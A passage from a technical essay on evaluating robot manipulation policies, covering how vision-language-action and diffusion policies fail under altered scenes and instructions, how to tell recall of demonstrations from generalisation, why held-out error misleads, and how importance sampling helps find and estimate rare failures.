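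The best of the five models that Wang and colleagues trained, π0.5, succeeded in 65.2% of episodes at level 1, 53.2% at level 2, 36.0% at level 3, 24.1% at level 4 and 18.0% at level 5. The rewording at level 5 removed a quarter of π0.5's remaining successes, a larger share than the 18% it lost between levels 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues call this last drop modest, and it averages only 3.3 percentage points across the five models, but few successes were left to lose by then.

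Level 4 also measures separately two problems that a single score would combine. π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time when the scene contained lookalikes and 7.2% of the time when the target itself was of an unfamiliar kind.

The scores are low even at level 1, where little has changed, which means that much of the difficulty does not come from the alterations. One cause may be the time limit, which is 1.1 times the length of the average human demonstration. It is therefore better to compare the score at each level with the score at level 1 than with 100%.

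*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (2026) introduces another variant, LIBERO-Gen, which tests new combinations of familiar elements. π0.5 was again the best model, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. High-scoring models tended both to ignore changes in meaning and to fail after trivial changes in the surroundings.

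### The same test on a real arm

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-robot test that other laboratories can reproduce for about $1,050. A small arm works inside a photographer's light box, and an overlay on the camera image shows the tester where to put each object. Nine policies learned ten tasks from 50 demonstrations each. Each policy then had 150 trials with familiar kinds of scene and 120 with new colours, numbers of objects or numbers of repetitions.

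Two of the tasks have no altered version, so the published averages for familiar and altered scenes cover different tasks. The table below gives the familiar-scene average recalculated over the eight tasks that have both versions (success rates in per cent).

| Policy | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56 | 39 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42 | 35 |
| MolmoAct2 | 40 | 47 |
| SmolVLA | 30 | 27 |
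| ACT (no pretraining on other robot data) | 20 | 8 |

On the altered scenes, ACT's success rate fell by more than half, while MolmoAct2's rose slightly. That rise is about one standard error, so it may be chance, but MolmoAct2 shows no sign of the collapse seen in LIBERO-PRO.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. π0.5 put bread on a plate of a new colour in 93% of trials, compared with 80% for familiar colours, but a new plate colour hardly changes the movement required. Its success rate fell from 27% to 7% when the instruction specified a new number of button presses, and from 40% to zero for a new number of bowl lifts. No policy succeeded in more than 27% of trials on any altered counting task.

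Huang and colleagues also made two changes that left the task the same. When they turned off the box's lights, π0.5's success rate at folding a towel fell from 100% to 73%. When they moved the camera on the arm's wrist 2 cm to the left, the rate fell to 40%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the second drop is too large to be chance. The LIBERO-Plus scores may therefore overstate how well robots cope with a displaced camera outside simulation.

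### Was the altered task fair?

A policy that fails after a change to the scene or instruction may have faced a test that no policy could pass. A moved object may be out of reach, or a changed task may need something that the demonstrations never showed.

Ide and colleagues used a separate VLA, VLA-JEPA, to check that the task was still possible after they changed the scene. They moved the target in LIBERO's Object tasks by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the 27 of 50 placements where VLA-JEPA succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 both score about 98% on the standard test, but on these placements X-VLA succeeded 22.1% of the time and π0.5 89.5%. The task was clearly possible, so X-VLA's failures came from the model itself.

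The changes in LIBERO-PRO seem to be much harsher. VLA-JEPA, which handled more than half of those placements, scores 4.2% when LIBERO-PRO moves the objects, according to the comparison by Liang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues say this part of the benchmark swaps the objects' positions, so a position memorised in training may now hold the wrong object.

Many of the changed tasks are solvable. Tang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and it succeeded in 57.4% of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. It succeeded in 74.4% of the standard tasks, fewer than the VLAs did, so better control of the arm doesn't explain its advantage on the changed ones.

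But the demonstrations may not determine how to do a task, even when it is physically possible. If the can of soup is always in the same spot in the recordings, they don't show whether to go to the can or to the spot. The maze demonstrations had the same ambiguity because the goal was always in the same corner. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues object to the LIBERO extensions on these grounds, arguing that the original training data encourage overfitting and that most policies then score so low that the tests barely distinguish them.

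Ide and colleagues found that training on narrow data can damage a broader skill that a policy already has. They further trained π0.5 on single tasks, using demonstrations that never showed the object in the new positions used for testing. In one task, the policy still succeeded in 100% of standard episodes, but its success rate with the object in new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison of learning methods is unfair if it tests something the training data leave ambiguous, so the training set should vary whatever the test varies. But for someone about to put the robot in a kitchen, the failure matters just as much whether the method or the data caused it.

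### When the instruction is redundant

The arm's unchanged behaviour when given "xxx" is weaker evidence against the policy than it seems, because the instruction carried almost no information in that scene. Each of LIBERO's Object tasks has its own arrangement of groceries, so a policy can identify the item to fetch from the picture alone. This is why the lookup baseline worked without the instruction on the Object tasks but not on the Goal tasks.

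Ide and colleagues ran the more informative test on the Goal tasks. They gave each policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene and recorded which of the two tasks it completed. The policies completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the original one, so they do use the instruction when the scene alone does not determine the task.

This still doesn't require understanding, because all ten tasks were in the training data. A policy could use the instruction as a label for retrieving a stored motion, as the lookup baseline did. The low scores on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks fit this explanation, because no stored motion matches the new instructions.

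Wilcox and colleagues fill every scene with several objects and destinations from the training tasks, so the image alone never determines the task. After a failed episode, they check whether the robot completed a different possible task, such as putting the apple in the basket when the instruction named the orange. A robot that does so can control its arm but has followed the instruction wrongly. They found that the policies often interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to carry it out.

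Another problem with tests that use meaningless instructions or missing objects is that they have no agreed right answer. No demonstration shows the arm staying still, and most policies have no way to decline. A policy that grasps at nothing is certainly not checking whether the object is there, which is useful to know, but it was never taught a right action for that situation.

### Failures that are not recall

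Policies also fail altered tests for reasons unrelated to stored actions. Ide and colleagues found that the LIBERO-Plus software adds its own settings to the end of the instruction in 84.7% of the benchmark's variants, so a request to fetch the alphabet soup might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success rate of one small model, SmolVLA-LP, from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object variants. For eight of the ten models, removing it changed the success rate by at most 8.2 percentage points.

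On the standard Object tasks, adding even two ordinary, irrelevant words lowered SmolVLA-LP's success by 76 points. SmolVLA-LP was also among the models that switched tasks correctly when the instruction changed, so it used the instruction but was sensitive to irrelevant words.

The number of actions a policy executes between observations can affect its success as much as what it has learned. The same π0.5 network succeeded on 40.2% of the moved objects when it executed 50 actions (2.5 seconds) between observations, and on 89.5% when it executed ten. An evaluator who tested it only with 50 actions might have blamed memorisation for failures that came mostly from acting too long without a new observation. X-VLA stayed at 22% when Ide and colleagues reduced the number from 30 to ten, so its failures need a different explanation.

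Limited history is another likely cause of the counting failures on the real arm. Yin and colleagues point out that most VLAs act on a single image or less than a second of history. After the third button press, the scene may look exactly as it did after the second, and then the policy's input does not show whether it should stop.

The evaluator should record where the arm went as well as whether it succeeded. A policy that recalls its demonstrations goes to the old place or fetches the old object, whereas one with poor control goes to the right object and drops it. Successful episodes are also worth checking, since *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) warns that success rates may mask a decline in how the robot moves. The evaluator can judge large differences in movement by eye, but for small ones it is better to measure the distance to the demonstrated actions.

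### A test matrix for one pick-and-place task

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a soup can in a basket, with a sauce bottle also on the table. Its training demonstrations include both "put the can in the basket" and "put the bottle in the basket", and the two objects always start in the same places. The evaluator can run the following tests.

| Change | Right behaviour | What a policy that repeats the can motion does |
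|---|---|---|
| None | Fetches the can | Fetches the can |
| New tablecloth and dimmer light | Fetches the can | Fetches the can |
| Reworded instruction | Fetches the can | Fetches the can |
| Two neutral words added | Fetches the can | Fetches the can |
| Can moved by 2 cm, 5 cm or 10 cm | Follows the can | Reaches for the old place |
| Can and bottle swapped | Fetches the can | Fetches the bottle |
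| Instruction names the bottle | Fetches the bottle | Fetches the can |
| Swapped, and instruction names the bottle | Fetches the bottle | Fetches the bottle |
| Can removed | Set by the evaluator in advance, such as no grasp | Closes the gripper on air |

Two instructions and two arrangements give four cases, and different kinds of shortcut fail in different ones. Repeating the old motion succeeds in the row with both a swap and a new instruction, but that row is still useful in combination with the other three.

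| Policy | Can, original places | Bottle, original places | Can, swapped | Bottle, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches for the can's old place | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Always fetches the can | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Uses the name to choose a stored place | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Finds the named object | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

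The three shortcuts all average 50%, so the evaluator has to report the four cases separately. Real policies will produce messier patterns and may mix shortcuts.

Before the policy is tested, a person should steer the same arm through each altered task, except where the can is missing, to confirm that the task is possible. The evaluator should then use the same 20 starting arrangements in every row, apart from the intended change, and keep the number of actions between observations fixed. Given what happened with LIBERO-Plus, it also helps to save the exact text that reached the policy. The log for each episode should record which object or place the gripper reached first.

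Twenty episodes per condition are enough to detect a collapse in the success rate, but too few to measure a small decline. If the policy never succeeds in 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The matrix has 11 conditions, counting the three distances separately, so it requires 220 episodes, or a little over seven hours at two minutes each. An evaluator with less time could run only the four combinations of instruction and arrangement, plus the new tablecloth and light, in about three hours and 20 minutes.

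## Comparing the policy's actions with the demonstrated actions

In LIBERO-PRO, the robot arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the salad dressing used to be, visibly repeating a recorded motion. Subtler resemblances to the demonstrations have to be measured. An evaluator who has the demonstrations can compute how far the policy's movement is from each recorded movement and from the movement an expert would have made. Most research of this kind concerns diffusion policies.

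A diffusion policy outputs a short sequence of actions, such as the next 16 gripper positions. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise added to a recorded sequence, given the noisy sequence, the noise level and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts from random numbers and repeatedly predicts and removes noise until a usable sequence is left. The robot executes some or all of the sequence, observes its surroundings again and repeats the process. Flow policies, a closely related type that includes π0, work in much the same way.

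### Thirty recordings of a cup

He et al. trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations on a real robot arm. Each demonstration had the cup in a different position. The positions were evenly spaced across the workspace, except for a square in the middle that was left empty. Because there was only one demonstration per position, the demonstrations differed mainly in where the cup was rather than in how it was grasped.

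They then tested the policy in four kinds of scene. They put the cup between the recorded positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also left the cup at a recorded position and added distractions, such as a roll of tape, a hammer or shadows. In the most extreme cases, they replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog.

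To measure recall, they defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − d(policy, nearest recording) / d(nearest recording, second-nearest recording)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two movements. If the policy's movement is 1 cm from the nearest recording, and that recording is 10 cm from the second-nearest, the score is 0.9. An exact repetition scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5.

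The policy's movements almost exactly matched a recorded demonstration in every kind of test. When the cup was placed between four recorded positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the four recorded movements rather than blending them. When shown unfamiliar images, it tended to reproduce the same one or two recordings. He et al. concluded that a diffusion policy trained on so few demonstrations works essentially as a lookup table.

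### When a high similarity score is informative

The score ignores whether the movement was any good, and near the demonstrations even a policy that generalises perfectly gets a high score.

Suppose the recorded positions form a square grid with 10 cm between neighbours, and the arm always moves to the cup in a straight line. The correct movement scores 0.9 if the cup is 1 cm from a recorded position, but only 0.29 if the cup is in the centre of a grid square, where a repeated recording scores 1. A perfect policy would average about 0.62 over the whole grid. A score of 0.9 is therefore strong evidence of recall when the cup is in the centre of a square, but no evidence of it when the cup is 1 cm from a corner.

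In the tests with distractions, a score close to 1 does not show whether the policy was replaying recordings or had learned to ignore tape and shadows. The cup was still at a recorded position, so repeating the recording for that position was correct in either case. The policy's mistakes are more informative. In two of seven scenes with distractions, it chose the recording for a different cup position, so its movement was wrong but still a stored one.

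The best evidence comes from the cups placed between recorded positions, where the right movement differed from every recording. He and colleagues plot individual cases from these tests. They report success rates only for the 30 recorded positions, so it is unclear how often the robot grasped a cup placed between them.

The score is also misleading when recordings are close together. If the two nearest recordings are 2 mm apart and the policy is 3 mm from the nearer one, the score is −0.5, even though all three movements are practically the same. The evaluator should also report the distances in centimetres.

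A better comparison is with a new expert recording, which shows how close to the stored data a movement would be without any copying. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, use the ratio

R = average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training action / average distance from new expert actions to the nearest training action

If the policy's actions lie 4 mm from the training data on average and new expert actions lie 10 mm away, R is 0.4. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task and trained two policies on separate sets of 200, keeping the other 600 for testing. R fell for both policies late in training. The two policies' actions for the same observations became more alike at first and then less alike, as one would expect if each policy was fitting its own training demonstrations more and more closely.

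A low R alone does not prove copying, because human movements contain small wobbles, and a policy that smooths them out may be closer to the recordings than another human attempt is. The divergence between the two policies is harder to explain by smoothing, which should not by itself make them disagree.

To test for memorisation, the evaluator should choose starting states where the expert's movement is far from every recording, then measure how far the policy's movement is from the expert's and from the recordings.

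| Policy's movement | Close to what the expert does | Far from what the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a recording | Cannot happen if the test states are well chosen | Recall of an unsuitable movement |
| Far from every recording | Generalisation | Some other fault, or a different valid solution |

The last cell shows why the evaluator also has to let the robot finish the episode. If the expert goes round an obstacle on the left, a policy that steers the robot round it on the right differs greatly from the expert's movement but may still succeed.

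### Replacing the network with a lookup table

If a diffusion policy only looks up recordings, an actual lookup table should do about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT), which uses the same kind of image network as the lookup baseline VINN. ALT computes features for every recorded moment from the two camera images and, in some versions, the arm's position. At run time it finds the stored moment whose features are most similar to the current ones and executes the actions recorded from that moment on. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, ALT signals that the scene is unfamiliar, and the robot can switch to a safe fallback.

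The table compares ALT, using images only and a threshold of 0.75, with the diffusion policy and with a lookup that compares raw pixels.

| Policy | Success at the 30 recorded positions | Right recording in seven scenes with distractions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5 | 2.65 s |
| Pixel lookup | 63.3% | 6 | 0.09 s |
| ALT | 100% | 5, with a warning in the other 2 | 0.009 s |

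ALT needed about 0.3% of the diffusion policy's computing time and less than 1% of its memory (45.5 MB against 5.3 GB). In an offline check, pixel lookup chose the right recording for all 30 positions, but it completed only 63.3% of the attempts on the robot, so a correct match does not guarantee success.

The warning signal depends heavily on its threshold. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, ALT gave a warning in all seven scenes, including the five it had handled correctly at 0.75. They report that ALT needed careful tuning.

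These results show that recall is enough to grasp a cup from a recorded position. They don't show that the diffusion policy uses recall, just as a strong lookup baseline on LIBERO doesn't show how the other policies work. The similarity scores are better evidence that the diffusion policy uses recall.

He and colleagues do not regard recall as a defect, because the robot can switch to a different recording at its next observation. With few demonstrations, a network also has too little data to learn how a movement should change with the cup's position, whereas each recorded movement has worked at least once. They expect that diffusion policies may start to generalise with much larger datasets. The revised version of their paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), still describes recall as beneficial when data are sparse, but it also reports that a model with substantial pretraining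 interpolated between actions and coped with unfamiliar images.

How far recall can take a robot depends on how much error the task tolerates. Suppose the cup can stand anywhere in a 10 cm square. If a grasp still works when the gripper is 3 cm off, nine well-placed recordings are enough to cover the square. If the task is to insert a peg and the tolerance is 2 mm, it takes about 1,300. (The robot might manage with fewer by switching between recordings as it goes.)

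### A precise task where lookup fails

In *Much Ado About Noising*, a study mainly of why diffusion and flow policies do well, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested lookup on a high-precision task. On 28 benchmarks, they compared flow policies with ordinary regression, where a network outputs the actions in one step, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies had a clear lead only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as Tool-Hang, in which a simulated arm inserts a hook into a stand and hangs a tool on it.

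In an appendix, Pan and colleagues examine the idea that such policies learn a lookup table. They ran VINN on Tool-Hang, using the simulator's state instead of images and a weighted average of the five nearest neighbours. Its success rate was 0% when it chose one action at a time, 4% with sequences of eight actions, 12% with 16 and 2% with 32. In their other experiments on Tool-Hang with the original human demonstrations, flow policies averaged 78% and regression policies 58%. They accept that lookup might explain success on easier tasks, such as moving a can, but consider it insufficient for Tool-Hang.

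The 12% is a result for one particular lookup, though. A network may have learned a much better measure of similarity than distance between raw state values, and averaging five movements may lose the precision that an insertion needs. Mishra and Manchester's results on the Square task showed that combining recorded actions more carefully can do far better than copying the nearest neighbour. Pan and colleagues have shown that a simple lookup can't do Tool-Hang, but this doesn't establish how much a trained network relies on recall there.

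They also measured how policies behave slightly off the expert's path. They added noise to the expert's actions, ran the simulator to see where this led, and asked the policy for an action a in the resulting state. They then took the actions a_1, …, a_k from the k nearest recorded states and computed

min over c_1, …, c_k of ‖a − (c_1 a_1 + … + c_k a_k)‖

Pan and colleagues measure the distance from the policy's action to the closest combination of actions demonstrated in neighbouring states, and call a small distance *manifold adherence*. On Tool-Hang, flow policies adhered better than regression policies, even though the two had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. A simplified policy with only two noise-removal steps also adhered better than regression, and it matched the flow policies' success. Pan and colleagues suspect that adherence helps by keeping errors out of the directions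 that matter most, but they cannot yet explain why flow policies adhere better.

Manifold adherence can't distinguish recall from blending. The distance is zero whether a policy copies one neighbour's action or averages the actions of two neighbours. It is also zero if the policy doubles a neighbour's action, because the weights can take any value. High adherence is therefore compatible with the lookup hypothesis.

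The two papers mostly measure different things. He and colleagues measured how close a policy's movements came to single recordings in a forgiving task with 30 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues tested whether one lookup method could succeed at a precise task, and measured how close the policies' actions came to combinations of recorded ones. The papers conflict only if the lookup hypothesis is supposed to hold for diffusion policies in general. Neither paper tests this directly by computing the similarity score on Tool-Hang in states where the right action differs from every recorded one.

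### How the amount of data affects memorisation

Mathematical work on diffusion models gives a reason to expect memorisation. Suppose the training data contain actions a_1, …, a_n for one particular observation, and the network receives a noisy action x (rescaled so that only the added noise has changed it). The guess at the original action that minimises the training error is

â = Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / 2r²)

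where r is the noise level. Say that x lies 1 cm from one recorded action and 2 cm from another. At r = 1 cm, the nearer action gets 82% of the weight, and at r = 0.5 cm it gets 99.8%. As the policy removes the noise, its guess settles on a single recorded action. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore output only recorded actions.

In robot data, almost every observation occurs only once, so the sum has a single term and the perfect network always returns the one action demonstrated for that observation. Consistent with this, the flow policies tested by Pan and colleagues produced a single cluster of actions in states where several different actions would have been reasonable. Using the average of 64 sampled actions instead of one random sample lowered success on Tool-Hang only from 80% to 76%, which would be surprising if the policy were switching at random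 between very different movements.

But the formula covers only observations in the training data, so the training error does not constrain the output for a new observation. Similarly, the demonstrations on the five-by-five floor do not determine what the robot does on the other sixteen tiles. Whether the network copies the nearest recording or produces something new depends on its design and training.

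*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an artificial task with four equally good options for every observation. Its test for copying avoids the main weakness of the similarity score. Only one of the 16 numbers in each action matters for the task, and the demonstrator draws the other 15 at random. A correct policy does not need to reproduce those 15 numbers, so an action that matches a recorded one in all 16 is almost certainly a copy. The paper counts an action as retrieved if its distance to a recorded one is at most 5% of the usual distance between two of the demonstrator's actions. Almost none of the demonstrator's new actions met this criterion.

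With 1,000 training examples, each with its own observation, the policy often retrieved the stored actions when it was given those observations again. With 100,000 examples, it retrieved almost none and spread its actions over the four options roughly as the demonstrator did. When the policy trained on the smaller set was given new observations, it retrieved stored actions less often the farther those observations were from the training data, but it still gave only one action for each observation. In the cup experiment, by contrast, the policy kept returning to recorded movements even when it was given a photograph of a cat.

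The figure of 100,000 does not carry over to robots. Successive moments of a demonstration are nearly identical, so a recording with hundreds of time steps contains far fewer independent examples. The number of examples needed also depends on the task, the network and the length of training.

In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on 20 to 200 demonstrations of simulated tasks. An ordinary diffusion policy's success rate rose from 48% to 90% at pushing a T-shaped block into place, and from 47% to 93% on the Square task. A lookup policy also improves with more demonstrations, as the lookup baseline on LIBERO did, so these gains are not evidence of a shift from recall to generalisation.

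PAC-DP is a training method meant to reduce overfitting. It learns a probability distribution over the network's weights and penalises that distribution for moving far from where it began. With 20 demonstrations of moving a can, PAC-DP succeeded 90.6% of the time in the best of several settings, compared with 78.1% for the ordinary policy. Averaged over all the settings, PAC-DP reached 86.8%, and the same kind of network without the penalty reached 85.9%, so the penalty added little on this task. Yeganegi and colleagues did not measure how close the policies' actions came to the recorded ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about memorisation.

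### Why held-out action error is a poor guide to success

Developers often set aside some demonstrations during training and measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's on them. The policy's success at the task can improve while this error rises, so a rise is not reliable evidence that the policy has begun to memorise and will do worse.

For example, in a held-out demonstration for the robot on the tiles, the expert goes right along the bottom row and then up. A policy that always goes up first and then right disagrees with the expert on four of the eight tiles, an error of 50%, but reaches the dock every time. Another policy disagrees on only one tile, an error of 12.5%, but it drives into the outer wall there and never reaches the dock.

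Robot arms have the same problem, with the added complication that the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. An arm that carries a tool across a table 2 cm too high may do no harm, but an arm that is 2 mm off to the side during an insertion will fail. Held-out error also doesn't show how errors compound, because it is measured only on states the expert visited.

Pan and colleagues compared the two measures on Tool-Hang. These are their results for two of the three network designs. "Steps" is the number of times a flow policy refines its output.

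| Network and method | Success | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-Transformer, regression | 18% | 0.084 |
| Chi-Transformer, flow, 1 step | 6% | 0.093 |
| Chi-Transformer, flow, 3 steps | 72% | 0.092 |
| Chi-Transformer, flow, 9 steps | 68% | 0.089 |
| Sudeep-DiT, regression | 20% | 0.063 |
| Sudeep-DiT, flow, 1 step | 62% | 0.082 |
| Sudeep-DiT, flow, 9 steps | 76% | 0.080 |

In the first network, going from one step to three raised success twelvefold but left the error almost unchanged. In the second network, regression had both the lowest error and the lowest success.

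For diffusion policies, "validation loss" usually means instead the error in predicting the added noise. When this error falls, the success rate can fall or rise. PAC-DP cut the error on held-out demonstrations by more than half on Square and Transport, but success fell from 92.0% to 90.0% on Square and from 76.1% to 70.1% on Transport. On Tool-Hang, the error fell from 0.065 to 0.013 and success rose from 40.1% to 73.8%.

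Stopping training when validation loss is lowest can also be a mistake. He et al. held out a third of their data for validation and found that the loss reached its minimum after about 650 training steps, when the policy could not yet reproduce even the movements it was training on.

### More reliable on some starts, worse on others

Sun and colleagues tracked policies during training to see what happens after validation loss starts to rise. They trained diffusion policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks, and π0.5 on 65 household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. They then ran each policy many times from the same starting conditions.

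Late in training, the error in predicting noise kept falling on the training demonstrations but rose on held-out ones at low noise levels, which correspond to the last refinements of an action. The rise was generally larger for observations with few similar ones in the training data. Average task success still held steady or kept improving.

Sun and colleagues ran 32 attempts at the threading task from each of 500 starting conditions. As training went on, the policy became very reliable from more of them, but the number from which it never succeeded also grew, and the average hid this growing split.

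To measure this, they used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same start succeeds, averaged over all starts. Suppose a policy first succeeds 50% of the time from each of two starts, and after more training succeeds 95% of the time from one and 10% from the other. Its average success rises from 50% to 52.5%, but its pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 82.6%. In the experiments, pass@k for large k peaked earlier in training than average success and often declined afterwards. Training on 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally made the decline smaller and sometimes delayed it.

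One experiment links this change to the rise in held-out error. The policy produced each action in ten refinement steps. When Sun and colleagues ran the last two steps with the network from an earlier stage of training, the late policy regained most of the earlier policy's advantage in pass@10, but its average success dropped. The late changes to those two steps had made the policy more reliable on average but less likely to succeed from difficult starts.

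The average distance between the policy's actions and the expert's generally improved with training, as average success did, so it showed no sign of a problem. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled many actions for each held-out observation and examined the full range of errors. The larger errors shrank throughout training because the policy's actions became more consistent. The smallest errors reached their minimum early and then grew, so even the closest sampled actions were moving away from the expert's.

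They use this to choose when to stop training without running the robot. Their rule gives each saved version of the policy one score for its smaller errors and another for its larger errors, then picks the version whose worse score is best. In the threading task, it picked the same version as a similar rule based on pass@k, which required thousands of simulated attempts.

They also tried the rule on a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, with five attempts from each of 20 starts. The rule selected the version from epoch 46 of 200, which beat the final version by 10 points on average success and 20 points on pass@5. With only 100 attempts per version, the difference in average success could easily be due to chance, and the difference in pass@5 amounts to four starts.

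## Finding rare failures and reporting them

An evaluator who sees no failures in 50 episodes has learned less than it may seem. If the policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is 6% after 50 clean episodes and 3% after 100, and it takes about 3,000 clean episodes to show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000. With one failure in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires some 4,700 episodes.

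The bound applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled, so clean episodes on floors without inner walls are no evidence about floors that have them. It also requires the episodes to be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs ten episodes in each of five kitchens, and success depends almost entirely on the kitchen. Then n is closer to five than to 50, and the bound on the share of kitchens where the policy fails is 45%.

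Retesting weakens the bound too. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes has a 22% chance of passing a 50-episode test without a failure. A developer who retrains it five times without improving it, and tests each version, has a 71% chance of getting at least one failure-free result to publish.

Showing that failures are very rare can take an impractical amount of testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A test drive of 100 million miles without an accident would be too short, because a car that averages one accident over that distance would have a 37% chance of completing it without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the company would need 300 million accident-free miles.

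Measuring a failure rate takes far more episodes than bounding it. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives the relative standard error of a rate measured by random testing as

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

To measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10%, the evaluator would need about 100,000 episodes.

### Searching with a failure predictor

The alternative is to look for failures where they are likely. Uesato and colleagues did this for two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell. The evaluator could choose the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

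The researchers trained a network to predict the probability of failure from given starting conditions. The finished humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, which gave far too few failures to learn from, so they used data from training, when earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so it could learn from the weak versions which starting conditions were difficult and then make predictions for the final one.

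The search draws a batch of starts from the usual distribution, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median over five agents).

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Repeating starts that caused failures in training | Found none | 10,000 |
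| Search with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes. Running the same number of random test episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

The saving in time was smaller than the saving in episodes because the predictor needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

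Behavioural cloning produces no record of failures, because the policy never acts during training. To collect failures, the evaluator would have to run saved earlier versions of the policy, or policies trained on fewer demonstrations, and include those episodes in the total number the evaluation used.

### From a search to a failure rate

A search that looks for trouble finds more of it than users would, so the share of failures in the search is not the policy's failure rate. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the search. If C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

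(1/n) × Σ W × C, with W = p(x)/q(x)

If the search draws a start 50 times as often as ordinary use would, each draw of that start counts for one fiftieth as much in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased as long as the search has some chance of drawing every start from which the policy can fail.

Suppose that 1% of contexts are hard and the policy fails in 10% of them, while it never fails in the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. An ordinary test of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of finding no failures. If the evaluator draws half of the 200 episodes from the hard contexts, about 10 of them will fail. The search draws hard contexts 50% of the time instead of 1%, so each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is

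10 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.001

Its standard error is about 0.0003. Random testing would need some 11,000 episodes to be as precise.

Uesato and colleagues show that when a good predictor f(x) replaces the two known groups, the estimate is most precise if q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). Relative to p(x), a start with a 1% chance of failure is then sampled one tenth as often as a start that is certain to fail, rather than one hundredth as often, as it would be without the square root. In their experiments, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate needs a sample of all the ways the agent fails.

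They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had not failed once, so there was no way to rank those 36. The version they chose using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

### Failures that the search misses

The small standard error in the worked example depends on the other 99% of contexts being safe. The evaluator ran only 100 episodes in those contexts, and by the 3/n rule, zero failures in 100 episodes is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

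If the policy also fails in 0.1% of those "easy" contexts, its true failure rate is about 0.002. Nine times out of ten, the 100 easy episodes contain no failure and the estimate stays near 0.001, half the true value. Most of the remaining tests contain one such failure, which has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 0.011. The estimate is unbiased because the many low results and few high ones average to the true rate, but an evaluator who runs one test will probably get an estimate that is too low.

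Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that because their predictor learns from weaker agents, it overlooks failures unlike any that those agents had. They argue that random testing would usually miss such failures too, and that a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

When Sun and colleagues tracked diffusion policies during training, the number of starts from which the policy never succeeded grew in the later stages, even as the average improved. A predictor trained on earlier versions would rate some of those starts as safe, which is a particular concern with imitation policies.

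Drawing a share λ of the test episodes from the ordinary distribution keeps every weight at or below 1/λ, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate as badly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this kind of mixture for rare errors of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it for control systems. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a full random test alongside the search and using the random test's result if that test finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

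### Searching for failures in robot policies

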